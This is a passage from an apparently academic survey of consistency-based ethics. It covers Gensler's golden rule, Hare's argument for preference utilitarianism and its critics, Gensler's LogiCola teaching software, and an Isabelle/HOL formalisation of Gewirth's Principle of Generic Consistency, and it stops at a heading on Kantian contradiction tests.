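Gensler's golden rule tests an act against what the agent is willing to accept, so people with strange enough wishes can pass the test while doing serious harm. Gensler gives three examples. Electra thinks electric shocks are pleasant, wants people to shock her, and shocks them. Mona hates herself, wants others to hate her, and hates them. Adolph is a Nazi who kills Jews and wants others to kill him if he turns out to be Jewish.

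### People who pass the test

Under the literal golden rule, all three should go ahead. The consistency golden rule doesn't forbid this, since none of them objects to being treated that way in the same situation.

Electra's attitudes are consistent with each other, and the fault lies in her false belief about electricity. A person's situation includes their likes and dislikes, so the words "in the same situation" mean that she should imagine getting a shock as someone who hates shocks. But she thinks shocks are pleasant, so she will imagine someone who enjoys them.

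Adolph is harder to correct, because he may know that his victims want to live. Hare discussed the same kind of person in *Freedom and Reason*. Suppose we show a Nazi convincing evidence that he and his wife are both children of Jewish parents. He can say, without contradicting himself, that he and his family should go to a concentration camp. Hare thought hardly any real Nazi would say this. We could then admit that we forged the evidence, and ask whether he still thinks as he did before. Hare called a Nazi who would accept his own death a fanatic, someone who puts an ideal above everybody's interests, including his own. In 1963 Hare conceded that his argument couldn't persuade such a person and relied on fanatics being very rare.

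A fanatic needn't even expect to keep his ideal if he changed places with his victims. Tännsjö (1983) describes a Nazi called Fritz, who realizes that he would never remain a Nazi if he were Jewish. But Fritz as he is now condemns that imagined Fritz as "degenerate", and wishes to be someone who would stand by Nazism even then. Let J mean "Fritz is Jewish" and K mean "others kill Fritz":

| Formula | Translation |
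|---|---|
| u:(J ⊃ !K) | Fritz now wants others to kill him if he is Jewish. |
| (J ⊃ u:∼!K) | If Fritz is Jewish, he wants them not to kill him. |

Tännsjö used the example of Fritz against the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson, who defended a form of universalism that sometimes allows us to ignore other people's interests. Tännsjö argued that on this view, Fritz's present attitude would be enough to give him the right to kill Jews.

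Gensler's rule can't show that Fritz is inconsistent, though it doesn't give him a right to do anything. It tests a person's present attitudes to imagined cases, so it allows a parent to punish little Will even though the parent would not want to be punished in Will's place. In the same way, Fritz disregards what he would want in his victim's place.

### What knowledge and imagination add

Gensler replies to all three examples by pointing out that the rule, properly worded, commands no particular act. This defends the rule against the charge that it commands wicked acts, but it doesn't protect the people Electra shocks. For that, Gensler relies on the further claims that consistency leads reliably to right action only when combined with such things as knowledge, imagination, rational desires and a healthy self-love, and that we can use reason against the flawed wishes themselves.

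Electra needs only to learn a fact, and a small electric shock may be enough to teach her. Mona needs to understand why she hates herself, stop fixating on her faults and see her good points. If she is religious, reflecting that God loves her may help. We can challenge Adolph's belief that Aryans are superior and racially pure. We can also help him see that he learned his hatred from family and friends who spread false stereotypes, and encourage him to get to know Jews personally. Gensler expects that Adolph would then stop wanting others to kill him if he were Jewish, so the golden rule would count against his killing Jews.

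Gensler sums up the procedure as KITA, for "Know, Imagine, Test, Act". You find out how your act would affect others, imagine having it done to you in the same situation, ask whether you are now willing for that to happen, and act only if you are.

Imagining is a separate step because people can know a fact without appreciating what it means for someone's life. Gensler retells a Brothers Grimm story about a family whose grandfather slobbers and spills his food. They make him eat alone, and after he breaks his bowl, they give him a cheap wooden one. Then the parents find their young son making another wooden bowl, which he says is for when they are old and have to eat alone. They bring the grandfather back to the table. The boy has made them picture themselves in the grandfather's place, and they object to what they see, even though he has told them nothing new about being old.

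In Electra's case, knowledge changes her wish, and the golden rule then connects the new wish to her act. The rule is still needed because someone who hates shocks could go on giving them to others without making any factual mistake. In Adolph's case, nearly all of the argument is about changing his wish, and by the time the rule can count against the killing, he has already lost much of his reason for it.

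If a wish is flawed because it leads to wrong acts, we need to know which acts are wrong before we can apply the test. Gensler avoids this circle by criticizing the wish's origins in false beliefs and social conditioning. But people also learn kindness from their families, so conditioning alone can't discredit a wish. We should instead ask whether the person would still have the wish if they understood where it came from and knew more.

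Richard Brandt had proposed a test of this kind in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", repeated and vivid confrontation with the relevant facts. The test requires no prior moral judgment, but nobody can know the result in advance. Adolph's hatred might survive, and we would then have to call it rational.

It is also hard to state these conditions formally. A simple norm of knowledge would be

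(Q ⊃ !u:Q)

which means "If Q is true, believe Q." This is formal in Gensler's sense, but it requires you to believe every truth, including how many spokes Detra's bicycle has. We could limit it to facts that would change what you consent to if you learned them. For this, we would need a way to refer to the case in which you learn Q but otherwise stay as you are. Gensler's ■ doesn't provide one, since it covers every actual or hypothetical case at once.

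Vividness is even harder to express. The formula u:A expresses belief but not degrees of belief. "You believe that Grandpa is unhappy" is true of the Grimms' parents both before and after they see the second bowl. To formalize the difference in vividness, we would need a new symbol and a rule for how imagining a fact affects what a person wants.

### Hare's three premises

Hare tried to supply such a rule in *Moral Thinking* (1981), claiming that anyone who fully knows what another person wants must have a corresponding desire. Coetzee (1992), in *Form and Substance in R.M. Hare's Utilitarianism*, traces the argument for utilitarianism through three decades of Hare's work and finds that he first made this claim in 1981. Until then, Hare had maintained that every logical step he needed came from the meanings of the moral words. Coetzee calls this claim the Knowledge Requirement, but it is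 more commonly called conditional reflection, Allan Gibbard's name for it.

The argument now has three main premises:

1. Universalizability: if you judge that an act ought to be done, you must make the same judgment about every case with the same universal properties, whichever person in it you happen to be.
2. Prescriptivity: if you accept that judgment, you prefer, on balance, that the act be done in all those cases.
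3. Conditional reflection: if you fully know that another person has a preference of a certain strength, you now have an equally strong preference about what should happen to you if you were in that person's position with that person's preferences.

In premise 2, Hare treats having a preference as accepting a prescription. What you want can therefore conflict with what you think ought to be done, just as two commands can.

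Premise 3 concerns only your own imagined case, so it doesn't imply that you want what is good for the other person. It also doesn't equate what you want now for an imagined case with what you would want if you were in it. Hare claims that you can't fully know what you would want in that case without having a matching wish now, and that this is a conceptual truth. If Hare is right, Fritz's position is impossible, because Fritz knows that he would want to live if he were Jewish, and if he fully knows this, he already wants, just as strongly, to be allowed to live in that case.

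### The bicycle and the car

Hare's example is a driver who can park only by moving someone else's bicycle, which the owner doesn't want moved. Hare gives no numbers, but suppose the driver wants to move it with strength 8 and the cyclist wants it left alone with strength 3. Suppose also that you are the driver and fully know what the cyclist wants. You now have two preferences of your own:

| Case | Your present preference | Strength |
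|---|---|---|
| You are the driver. | Move the bicycle. | 8 |
| You are the cyclist. | Leave the bicycle. | 3 |

The first preference comes from your wish to park and the second from conditional reflection. If you decide to make a moral judgment, universalizability requires you to give the same verdict on both cases, because they have the same universal properties. Prescriptivity requires you to prefer that verdict on balance. Hare maintains that you weigh the two preferences as you would any two conflicting wishes of your own, such as wanting to sleep late and wanting to catch a train. Your wish to park is stronger, by eight to three, so you conclude that the bicycle ought to be moved.

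Gale quotes a passage in which Hare then reverses the roles. Now you own the bicycle and someone else owns the car, but the driver's preference is still stronger. You start with a preference of strength 3 for leaving the bicycle where it is. When you learn how much the driver wants to park, you acquire a preference of strength 8 that the bicycle be moved if you were in the driver's position. So you again conclude that it ought to be moved. The verdict depends on the strength of the preferences, not on which was originally yours.

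The method extends to larger groups. If three neighbours would each be inconvenienced by the parked car, and each wants the bicycle left where it is with strength 2, the total against moving it is 3 + 6 = 9. This exceeds 8, so the bicycle ought to stay. The result is preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever best satisfies the preferences of everyone affected, weighted by strength.

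Hare's earlier argument about debt worked only because the creditor B himself hated the idea of going to jail. The new version does not depend on B's own feelings about jail. If the debtor A would hate going to jail, then by fully knowing this, B comes to hate the idea of being jailed in A's place just as much.

### What happens to the fanatic

Suppose a Nazi's desire to have a man killed has strength 20 and the man's desire to live has strength 100. If the Nazi fully knows this, he now has a desire of strength 100 to be allowed to live if he were in the man's place. Unless something else outweighs this desire, he can't prefer on balance that people like the man be killed, so he can't sincerely say that they ought to be.

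Hare therefore distinguished two kinds of fanatic. The first hasn't faced the facts or thought clearly, so he hasn't carried out the argument and his case doesn't show that it fails. Most real Nazis are of this kind. The second has done all this and still holds his view. He must want the man dead with a strength above 100, and in that case his view is also the utilitarian one. Hare thought nobody had preferences that strong in practice.

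Hare imagined ideal thinkers, called archangels, who have superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and are never partial to themselves. If the argument is sound, archangels never disagree about what anyone ought to do. Sobel explains in *‘Objective Prescriptions’, A Possible ‘Patch’ for Universal Prescriptivism* that this agreement would let Hare call some moral opinions mistaken, even though he didn't believe in moral facts. If one person thinks you ought to return a book and another thinks you ought not to, at least one of them is mistaken, because at least one disagrees with the archangels.

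Sobel notes that we would have to ask archangels for advice rather than copy what they would do. Suppose you have a troubled friend who will heap abuse on you if you visit. An archangel in your position could bear it and offer comfort. But if you would lose your temper and say something cruel, the archangel might advise you to stay away.

Some critics find Hare's treatment of the fanatic more troubling than the fanatic himself. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), Bernard Williams imagined a society in which most people dislike the mere presence of a harmless racial minority, and asked why a utilitarian should count that dislike at all. Hare's method does count it, so any prejudice can prevail if enough people share it. For example, if 1,000 people each want a family gone with strength 1, and the family's wishes to stay add up to 400, the majority's wish prevails.

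Hare had two replies to this kind of example. One is that the majority's dislike might not last if they saw the facts clearly, which is also Gensler's remedy for Adolph. The other distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. In everyday life we should follow firm, simple principles, such as a ban on persecuting minorities, because people who calculate each case do worse. We need to calculate only when we choose those principles or find them in conflict, and we should choose them for the world as it is, not for invented cases. This is a sensible answer about what to teach people, but it doesn't change what the method implies if a case like Williams's really occurs.

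### Does knowing a wish mean sharing it?

Hare's best example of conditional reflection is pain. If someone claims to know exactly what your toothache is like but has no wish to avoid it were they in your place, we may well doubt that they know. Hare also thought that the word "I" is partly prescriptive, so that to think of the person in the dentist's chair as me is already to care about what that person wants.

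Williams objected in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that cruel people need to understand suffering as well as kind people do. This understanding distinguishes them from people who are merely brutal or indifferent. A torturer may know precisely how the victim feels and use the knowledge to make things worse. But this doesn't refute premise 3 as Hare stated it, since the torturer may still want someone to stop the torture if he were the victim. A counterexample would have to be someone who knows what they would want in an imagined case but doesn't now want it for that case.

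Little Will isn't a decisive example. His parent knows that a child in his position would hate being punished. Hare can say that the parent does now have a corresponding wish not to be punished in Will's place, but that Will's later preference for being alive outweighs it. A better example is a woman who knows that she would crave a drug intensely if she became addicted to it. She may now want nobody to give it to her in that case, and may find that she has no contrary wish, not even one that has been outweighed.

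Hare could reply that she doesn't fully know what the craving is like. But if we treat the missing wish as proof of missing knowledge, no example could count against the premise. To "fully know" a preference would then mean to know about it and be moved by it. Fritz could know everything else about his victims without fully knowing their wishes in this sense, and Hare would have to explain why stopping there is irrational.

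Hare's decision-maker has to regard the cyclist in the imagined case as himself and treat the cyclist's reasons for wanting things as his own. Coetzee objects that we can't make sense of this identity, and that the decision-maker can therefore know about the cyclist's motives but never properly have them.

Hare can answer part of this, because premise 3 requires the driver to form a new wish of their own about an imagined case, not to have the cyclist's wish. But the driver is supposed to form this wish because they think of the cyclist in that case as "me". If the driver can do this only by already caring what the cyclist wants, the premise assumes the concern it is meant to produce.

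Sobel agrees with the critics that the meanings of "ought" and "I" aren't enough to make Hare's premises true. The premises might still describe how most people respond when they imagine being someone else. But then Hare couldn't say that archangels necessarily agree, and a fanatic who didn't respond this way would be unusual but not confused.

### Do the two wishes conflict?

Even if we grant all three premises, the way Hare adds up the preferences is a problem. If you want an umbrella if it rains and sunglasses if it's sunny, your wishes don't conflict. Similarly, you can want the bicycle moved in the case where you are the driver and left alone in the case where you are the cyclist. Both wishes can be satisfied, so you don't need to weigh one against the other. G. F. Schueler and Persson each made this objection in the 1980s, and Wlodek Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg called it the no-conflict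 problem in *What If I Were in His Shoes?* (1996).

Universalizability produces a conflict, since you can't make opposite moral judgments about the two cases. But it doesn't determine how to resolve the conflict. You could also avoid the conflict by moving the bicycle without making any moral judgment.

Rabinowicz (2010) returned to Hare's argument in *Utylitaryzm preferencji poprzez zmianę preferencji?* ("Preference utilitarianism through preference change?"). One possible way to fill the gap in the argument is through preference change. You begin with different preferences about the different cases, and you must change them until a single preference covers all the cases. A natural proposal is to change them as little as possible.

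Whether this leads to utilitarianism depends on how we measure change. Suppose there are two bicycles in the way, with different owners. You want to move them with strength 8, and each owner wants them left alone with strength 3. If we count preferences for moving them as positive, your preferences about the three positions are 8, −3 and −3. We can look for the single number that is closest to all three:

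| Measure of total change | Closest single preference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the squares of the changes. | 2/3, the average | Move the bicycles. |
| Add up the sizes of the changes. | −3, the median | Leave the bicycles. |

The average always agrees with utilitarianism, because it is positive exactly when the total is positive. The median gives a different answer here and works more like a majority vote. Both methods produce one verdict for all three positions, so universalizability allows either. Hare could defend the average by saying that you would use it if you were equally likely to be any of the three people. But the driver knows which of them he is, and the requirement to judge their cases alike doesn't imply that he must choose as if he didn't know.

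The no-conflict problem doesn't arise on Zeno Vendler's view. *Changing Places?* (1988) argues that when you imagine being the cyclist, you imagine this same situation from the cyclist's point of view, not a different possible situation. Leibniz's view about things that are exactly alike has the same consequence for Gensler's exactly reversed situations. If Vendler is right, your two wishes concern the same bicycle on the same street, so they conflict.

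But this makes conditional reflection much harder to believe. It would then imply that if you fully know how much the cyclist wants the bicycle left alone, you come to want this bicycle left alone here and now, just as much as the cyclist does. Anyone who fully knew what other people wanted would therefore care about their wishes as much as their own before making any moral judgment. The argument would no longer need universalizability, and Williams's torturer, who knows what the victim wants and wants the opposite, would be a direct counterexample to the premise.

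### Does everyone's wish count equally?

Gale grants Hare's account of moral language for the sake of argument, but denies that it leads to utilitarianism. Utilitarians give equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them. In *Freedom and Reason*, Hare claimed that the principle "Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" follows from universalizability. Gale replies that universalizability requires only that we treat like cases alike. The principle "An owner's wishes about their own property count triple" satisfies this requirement, as long as we apply it to every owner. Under this principle, the cyclist's 3 becomes 9, and you ought to leave the bicycle alone.

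This refutes the claim in *Freedom and Reason*, but Hare derives equality differently in *Moral Thinking*. Conditional reflection turns the cyclist's preference of strength 3 into a preference of yours with the same strength, and nothing in the argument triples it. If you want owners to have special protection, Hare counts this as one more preference and adds it to the total at its own strength.

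So Gale's objection now depends on whether a moral conviction is just another preference. Someone who believes in property rights probably doesn't think that owners should be protected only to the extent that people want them to be. Williams similarly complained that an agent who took on everybody's preferences, whom he called the World Agent, would have no convictions of his own by which to judge which preferences deserved to count. Hare could reply that people keep their convictions in everyday life and set them aside only for critical thinking. But this assumes that we should set them aside when we are thinking most carefully, which a believer in property rights denies.

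Few philosophers now accept Hare's derivation of utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy predicts that posterity is "unlikely to ratify the logical validity of his theory", but that readers will admire how he combined freedom with reason.

### Consistency without utilitarianism

Gensler's system doesn't include conditional reflection, and its rules can't prove even a simple version without strengths. Let S mean "you are in the cyclist's place" and L mean "the bicycle is left alone". The norm would be "Don't combine believing that you would want the bicycle left alone in the cyclist's place with not wanting it left alone if you are in that place." To prove it, we assume the forbidden combination:

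| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | (!u:(S ⊃ u:!L) • ∼!u:(S ⊃ !L)) | assumption |
| 2 | u | ∼(S ⊃ !L) | second half of 1, by B– |
| 3 | u | (S ⊃ u:!L) | first half of 1, by B+ |
| 4 | u | S | from 2 |
| 5 | u | ∼!L | from 2 |
| 6 | u | u:!L | from 3 and 4 |

Lines 5 and 6 don't contradict each other, because line 5 is an imperative, "Don't leave the bicycle alone", and line 6 is a statement that you want it left alone. B+ applies only to instructions about what to accept, so it can't be used on line 6, and the proof stops here.

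We could add conditional reflection as a new premise, but it would cause trouble in a system without strengths of preference. The parent of little Will wants to be punished if he is in Will's situation, and the premise would require him also to want not to be punished in that situation. Hare can weigh these wishes against each other, but in Gensler's logic they would simply be inconsistent. To accommodate the premise, Gensler would have to replace accepting or not accepting an imperative with degrees of preference, and add a rule for combining them.

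Gensler doesn't want the result either. He defends only a weak impartiality, which requires us to judge similar acts alike, and rejects the strong utilitarian kind, which requires us to promote everyone's good equally. In *Ethics and the Golden Rule* (2013), he also argues against reducing all of morality to the golden rule.

In Gensler's theory, two drivers who know all the facts and have vividly imagined the cyclist's position can disagree about whether the bicycle ought to be moved and both be consistent. One driver wouldn't mind someone moving her own bicycle in the same situation, so she can consistently move the cyclist's. The other thinks people should never touch each other's property and would object if someone moved his, so he can't. In Hare's theory, at least one of them must have made a mistake.

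## Software for teaching, checking and proving golden-rule principles

Gensler's proof of the golden rule is 35 lines long, and leaving out one exclamation mark would turn a command into a statement of fact. He wrote a program, LogiCola, that trains students to avoid such mistakes. Two logicians later used a proof assistant, a much more powerful kind of program, to check the argument for a related principle.

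### LogiCola and EthiCola

LogiCola, the program that accompanies *Introduction to Logic*, generates problems, marks the answers and records each student's progress. Gensler (2009) points out in *Teacher Manual for Introduction to Logic* that every student gets different problems, so students can share hints but can't copy answers. In translation exercises, students turn English sentences into formulas. In proof exercises, they derive a conclusion line by line and can ask for hints. For example, the program might highlight an if-then line and prompt them to check whether they already have its first part. The hints disappear as a student's score rises.

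The exercises cover belief and willing. In the textbook set for LogiCola's translations about willing, students symbolize the literal golden rule and then a don't-combine version, ∼(!u:!Aux • !u:∼!Axu). This version forbids acting to do A to X while wanting X not to do A to you, but it has no same-situation clause.

One of the proof exercises comes closer to the real theorem. Its premise is that a certain claim is evident to you, namely that hitting Al is all right only if his hitting you is all right too. Students have to derive a norm that forbids trying to hit Al while thinking it wrong for him to hit you. Gensler symbolizes "evident to you" as "you ought to believe". If Hua means "you hit Al", the proof goes like this:

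| Line | World | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | actual | O!u:(R!Hua ⊃ R!Hau) | premise |
| 2 | actual | (!u:!Hua • !u:∼R!Hau) | assumption |
| 3 | actual | !u:(R!Hua ⊃ R!Hau) | from 1, by Hare's Law |
| 4 | u | !Hua | first half of 2, by B+ |
| 5 | u | ∼R!Hau | second half of 2, by B+ |
| 6 | u | (R!Hua ⊃ R!Hau) | from 3, by B+ |
| 7 | u | ∼R!Hua | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | u | O∼!Hua | from 7 |
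| 9 | u | ∼!Hua | from 8, by Hare's Law |
| 10 | actual | ∼(!u:!Hua • !u:∼R!Hau) | 4 contradicts 9, so reject 2 |

Here the premise replaces universalizability. Gensler warns that this premise can be false, for example if Al is choking and needs a blow to dislodge his food. The full theorem avoids this problem by having you imagine that you are choking and Al hits you.

LogiCola probably has no exercise on the full golden-rule theorem. For the chapters on belief logic and the golden rule, Gensler assigns only the two LogiCola sets on belief logic. He goes through the golden-rule proof step by step in class and doesn't hold students responsible for the details.

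Gensler also compared test results from before and after he introduced LogiCola in 1988, with about 200 students in each group. The average rose from 77.4 to 85.0 percent. Gensler describes the students, tests and teaching as very similar, but the groups took the course at different times, so something else may have contributed to the rise. None of the tests covered belief logic or the golden rule. Gensler has since died, and the developer malikpiara rebuilt the program for the web as *LogiCola 3* to preserve it. ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the project to March 2024 and lists changes as late as September 2025.

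EthiCola is a simpler program that goes with Gensler's ethics textbook. *Harry Gensler's Teachers' Manual* (Gensler, 2015) describes an exercise for each chapter, with short summaries followed by multiple-choice questions in random order. Chapter topics include prescriptivism, consistency, the golden rule and moral rationality. The program records a student's best percentage on each exercise, and Gensler sometimes required at least 90 percent.

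EthiCola tests whether students understand the golden rule, but not whether they follow it. Both programs teach people, and neither helps control how a machine behaves.

### Gewirth's argument

In *Reason and Morality*, the American philosopher Alan Gewirth defended what he called the Principle of Generic Consistency. It holds that every agent is rationally committed to accepting that all agents have rights to freedom and well-being. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, describe it as, loosely speaking, an emendation of the golden rule. The argument is in the first person:

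| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| I act voluntarily for some purpose. | I am cycling to work. |
| My purpose is good, in the sense that I value it. | I value getting to work. |
| I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all. | I can't cycle to work if someone locks me up or breaks my legs. |
| So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me. | I must value them whatever else I value. |
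| So I have a claim right to them. | Other people ought not to interfere with them. |
| So every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being. | I ought not to interfere with Detra's. |

If Gewirth's argument works, it applies even to people who pass Gensler's test, such as Adolph, the Nazi who wants others to kill him if he turns out to be Jewish. Adolph acts for purposes, so he needs freedom and well-being, and the argument would commit him to recognizing his victims' right to them, whatever he wishes about his own death.

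Gewirth claimed that the last step, from "I" to "every agent", is purely logical. Gensler gets from one person to another by universalizability, which he assumes without proof.

### How a proof assistant handles "ought"

*Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2018) encodes this argument in Isabelle/HOL. Isabelle is a proof assistant, and HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can generalize about properties as well as individuals. A user writes definitions, axioms, a theorem and its proof, and Isabelle accepts the proof only if every step follows. Automatic provers can fill in small steps. A model finder called Nitpick searches for a small imaginary world in which a set of formulas is true. If it finds one for the axioms, they are consistent, and if it finds one where the axioms are true but a further claim is false, the claim doesn't follow from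 them.

Higher-order logic has no built-in symbols for "necessarily" or "ought". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller add them by semantic embedding, which treats a sentence as a function from possible worlds to truth values. For example, we can define necessity like this:

□φ ≡ λw. ∀v. (R w v → φ v)

The symbol λw introduces a function that takes a world w and returns "true" if φ is true in every world v that is possible relative to w. With this definition, Isabelle's existing provers can reason about necessity, and a user who wants a different logic only has to change a few definitions.

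Benzmüller and colleagues built a general method called LogiKEy on this technique. It has three layers: a logic, an ethical or legal theory stated in that logic, and applications of the theory. Problems in a higher layer can lead the user to revise a lower one. In their example, a company ought to process Peter's data lawfully, ought to erase the data if it hasn't done so, and ought not to erase it if it has. The company has processed the data unlawfully.

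In standard deontic logic, where "ought" means "true in all the ideal worlds", these rules and facts contradict each other. Because everything follows from a contradiction, the provers derived an obligation to kill someone called Mary. Benzmüller and colleagues then switched to a logic with conditional obligations, written O⟨φ|σ⟩ and read "given σ, it ought to be that φ". In this logic, Nitpick found a model of the rules and facts, and a countermodel to the obligation to kill Mary.

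For Gewirth's argument, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller use a conditional logic of this kind developed by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. The logic also includes unconditional obligations, but only to do things that are both possible and avoidable.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller combine it with David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I". Kaplan's logic evaluates a sentence relative to a context, which here consists of a speaker and a world. A sentence is indexically valid if it is true in every context, at that context's own world. Kaplan's example "I am here now" is true whenever someone says it, though the speaker could have been somewhere else. Gewirth held that agents must accept certain things from their own point of view, and Fuenmayor and Benzmüller interpret this "must" as indexical validity. They write □ᴰφ for "φ is indexically valid".

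### The premises and the two theorems

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several premises that Gewirth doesn't state in this form:

| Premise | Origin |
|---|---|
| If you act on a purpose, it is good for you. | Gewirth |
| If a purpose is good for you and you need something to achieve it, having that thing is good for you. | Gewirth |
| Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | Gewirth |
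| Anyone who is an agent is an agent in every context. | added |
| If something is possible, it ought to be so, given that it is good for you in every context. | added |
| Everyone could have freedom and well-being, and everyone could lack them. | added to fit the logic's rules about obligation |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible for it to be so. | added, but close to a passage in Gewirth |
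| Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if it is no longer possible. | added to define interference |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller define a claim right as an obligation that nobody interfere. By the last premise, whenever a state of affairs is no longer possible, somebody is interfering with it. So if a disease leaves you with no chance of well-being, the encoding implies that someone is interfering with your well-being. They also had to assume this premise in a stronger form than most of the other premises, as true in every world and not just indexically valid. With the weaker form, the provers could neither complete Gewirth's proof nor refute it.

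Isabelle verified two versions of the conclusion. In the weak version, published in October 2018, every agent can truly say "I have a claim right to my freedom and well-being", but agents need not recognize one another's rights. The strong version, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added in April 2019, is "Every agent has a claim right to freedom and well-being", and it is true from every agent's point of view. In their example, two speakers, X and Y, each regard themselves as agents, and Isabelle derives that Y must accept X's right and an obligation on everyone not to interfere with X.

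Nitpick found that the premises are consistent. Its model needed only one possible world until Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the assumption that everyone could have or lack freedom and well-being, and then it needed two. Nitpick also found countermodels to "Whatever is true ought to be true", a principle that would have made the logic useless for ethics if it were valid. According to Benzmüller and colleagues, the provers helped find and fix some minor issues in Gewirth's argument.

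### A premise that proves too much

The proof is valid and the premises are consistent, but this doesn't make the premises reasonable. The premise about what ought to be so if it is good for you is much stronger than it looks. In symbols:

◇φ → O⟨φ | □ᴰ Good a φ⟩

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller prove as a lemma that a conditional obligation requires some world where the condition and the obligatory thing are both true. Here the condition is that φ is good for a in every context, which is true in all worlds if it is true in one. The premise therefore implies that anything possible really is good for everyone in every context. Another lemma lets us drop an obligation's condition when it is necessary. It follows that anything that could happen, and could also fail to happen, ought to happen.

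For example, another premise implies that you could lack freedom and well-being, and that you could also have them. So you ought to lack them. We can similarly prove that someone ought to interfere with them, although the main theorem implies that nobody ought to. Nitpick still finds a model because this logic combines two obligations into one only if you can fulfil both, so conflicting obligations don't produce a contradiction.

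Benzmüller and colleagues' printed proof uses this flaw. It uses the premise about what ought to be so to derive that I have a good purpose in every context, without the earlier step that the purpose I am acting on is good for me. The formal argument would therefore give a claim right to anything the logic counts as an individual, whether or not it ever acts.

A weaker premise would fix this:

(□ᴰ Good a φ • ◇φ • ◇∼φ) → Oφ

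If something is good for you in every context, and is both possible and avoidable, then it ought to be so. We now have to prove that freedom and well-being are good for every agent in every context, which follows from the other premises. If I am an agent, I am an agent in every context. So in every context I have some purpose, that purpose is good for me, and I need freedom and well-being to achieve it. The rest of the proof works as before, but it now depends on agents acting for a purpose.

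But even the weaker premise assumes some concern for others. It covers what is good for any individual a, and its "ought" isn't relative to anyone's point of view. If I accept it, I already accept that what is good for Detra in every context ought to be so. An egoist would accept the premise only about their own good, and then the argument establishes only the weak version, in which each agent claims a right for themselves. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller are correct that the final step from one individual to all uses only logic, but that step depends on a moral assumption made earlier, in a premise that Gewirth didn't state.

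### An illustration: embedding Gensler's system

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's encoding has no operators for belief, will or consent, so it can't express Gensler's golden rule. The following illustrative sketch, which hasn't been run in Isabelle, shows how an embedding of Gensler's system might begin. Gensler's worlds contain imperatives as well as facts, so each world w has to specify both.

| Gensler's formula | Possible definition | Meaning |
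|---|---|---|
| S | done S | The facts of the world include S. |
| !S | told S | The imperatives of the world include "Do S". |
| □φ | λw. ∀v. φ v | φ is true in every world. |
| Oφ | λw. ∀v. (D w v → φ v) | φ is in every deontic world that depends on w. |
| ■φ | λw. ∀v. (H w v → φ v) | φ is in every hypothetical world that depends on w. |
| u:φ | accepts u φ | You accept φ (left undefined). |
| !u:φ | accept u φ | Accept φ (governed by B+ and B–). |

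To add Hare's Law, we need only stipulate that every world is one of its own deontic worlds, so anything in all of a world's deontic worlds is also in that world.

**Imperatives.** Because "done" and "told" are separate, "You are stealing, but don't" is consistent, as it should be. But O(done S) would also type-check in Isabelle, since both kinds of sentence are functions from worlds to truth values. Deontic worlds share the actual facts, so O(done S) would be true whenever you do S, and every theft would be obligatory. Gensler's grammar prevents this by attaching O only to imperatives. Enforcing this in Isabelle would require separate types for statements and imperatives, and a way to combine them in mixed formulas such as "If you get 100 percent, then celebrate."

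The sketch also uses the standard kind of "ought" that failed in the example about Peter's data. Let P mean "the company processes the data lawfully" and E mean "the company erases the data". The contradiction returns if we write the third rule as O∼(!P • !E). Writing it as ■(P ⊃ O∼!E) avoids the contradiction, because the rule then applies only when the company has in fact processed the data lawfully. Gensler's distinction between facts and imperatives can therefore serve some of the purposes of a conditional obligation, but only if we choose the right formula.

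**Restricted world prefixes.** To keep norms of consistency from becoming logical truths, Gensler allows B+ and B– to start only from the actual world and the deontic worlds that depend on it. In a semantic embedding, definitions normally apply in every world, so Isabelle could prove exactly what Gensler wants to block. One solution is to mark the permitted worlds with a predicate N and connect instructions to belief worlds only there:

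N w → (accept u φ w ↔ ∀v. (B u w v → φ v))

We would also have to give each person at least one belief world in each permitted world. Otherwise, a person with no belief worlds would trivially satisfy "Believe A and believe not-A", because no world would contain the contradiction. Universalizability needs a different restriction, since Gensler uses it inside belief worlds too.

**Universal properties.** Higher-order logic can quantify over properties, but (∃F) then covers every property, including "is all right" and "is done by me". If F can be "is all right", universalizability is trivial. The golden rule forbids nothing if a complete description can include "is done by me", because Detra's taking your bicycle then never fits the description of your taking hers.

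We could define a property as universal if it depends only on the facts and still applies to an act after we exchange any individuals throughout the world. By this definition, "is a theft of a neighbour's bicycle" is universal, but "is a theft of Detra's bicycle" is not, because the act becomes a theft of Pat's bicycle if Detra and Pat change places. However, the definition requires a second world for each exchange that differs from the first only in who occupies which place. Leibniz's view rules out such pairs of worlds, so we would have to assume in the encoding that he was wrong.

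In a semantic embedding, two sentences that are true in the same worlds are the same function. "Detra may take my bicycle" and "It is all right for Detra to take my bicycle" entail each other in Gensler's system, so consenting to the theft and believing that it would be all right would be indistinguishable in Isabelle. The encoding then couldn't represent a thief who believes the theft would be all right but objects anyway, even though Gensler wants to show that such a person is inconsistent. Representing formulas as strings of symbols and defining separately when they are true would keep the two attitudes distinct, but it would take more work and make the automatic provers harder to use.

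If someone solved these problems, Nitpick could help test Gensler's theorem as well as its proof. For example, we could remove the premise that "all right" entails consent, and Nitpick could look for a small model where someone takes Detra's bicycle and consistently objects to her taking theirs. Benzmüller and colleagues note that Isabelle's model finders search only finite models and failed on a logic of agency that needs infinite ones. Gensler's complete descriptions can be infinitely long, but a model with two people, one bicycle and a few worlds would need only finite descriptions.

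## Kantian contradiction tests written in modal logic

A maxim passes Kant's tests if you could coherently conceive of, and will, a world in which everyone follows it. Several researchers have written versions of these tests in logical notation so that a machine or its programmer can apply them. The researchers all have to decide what counts as a contradiction and who supplies the facts about the imagined world.

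### Hooker and Kim's generalization principle

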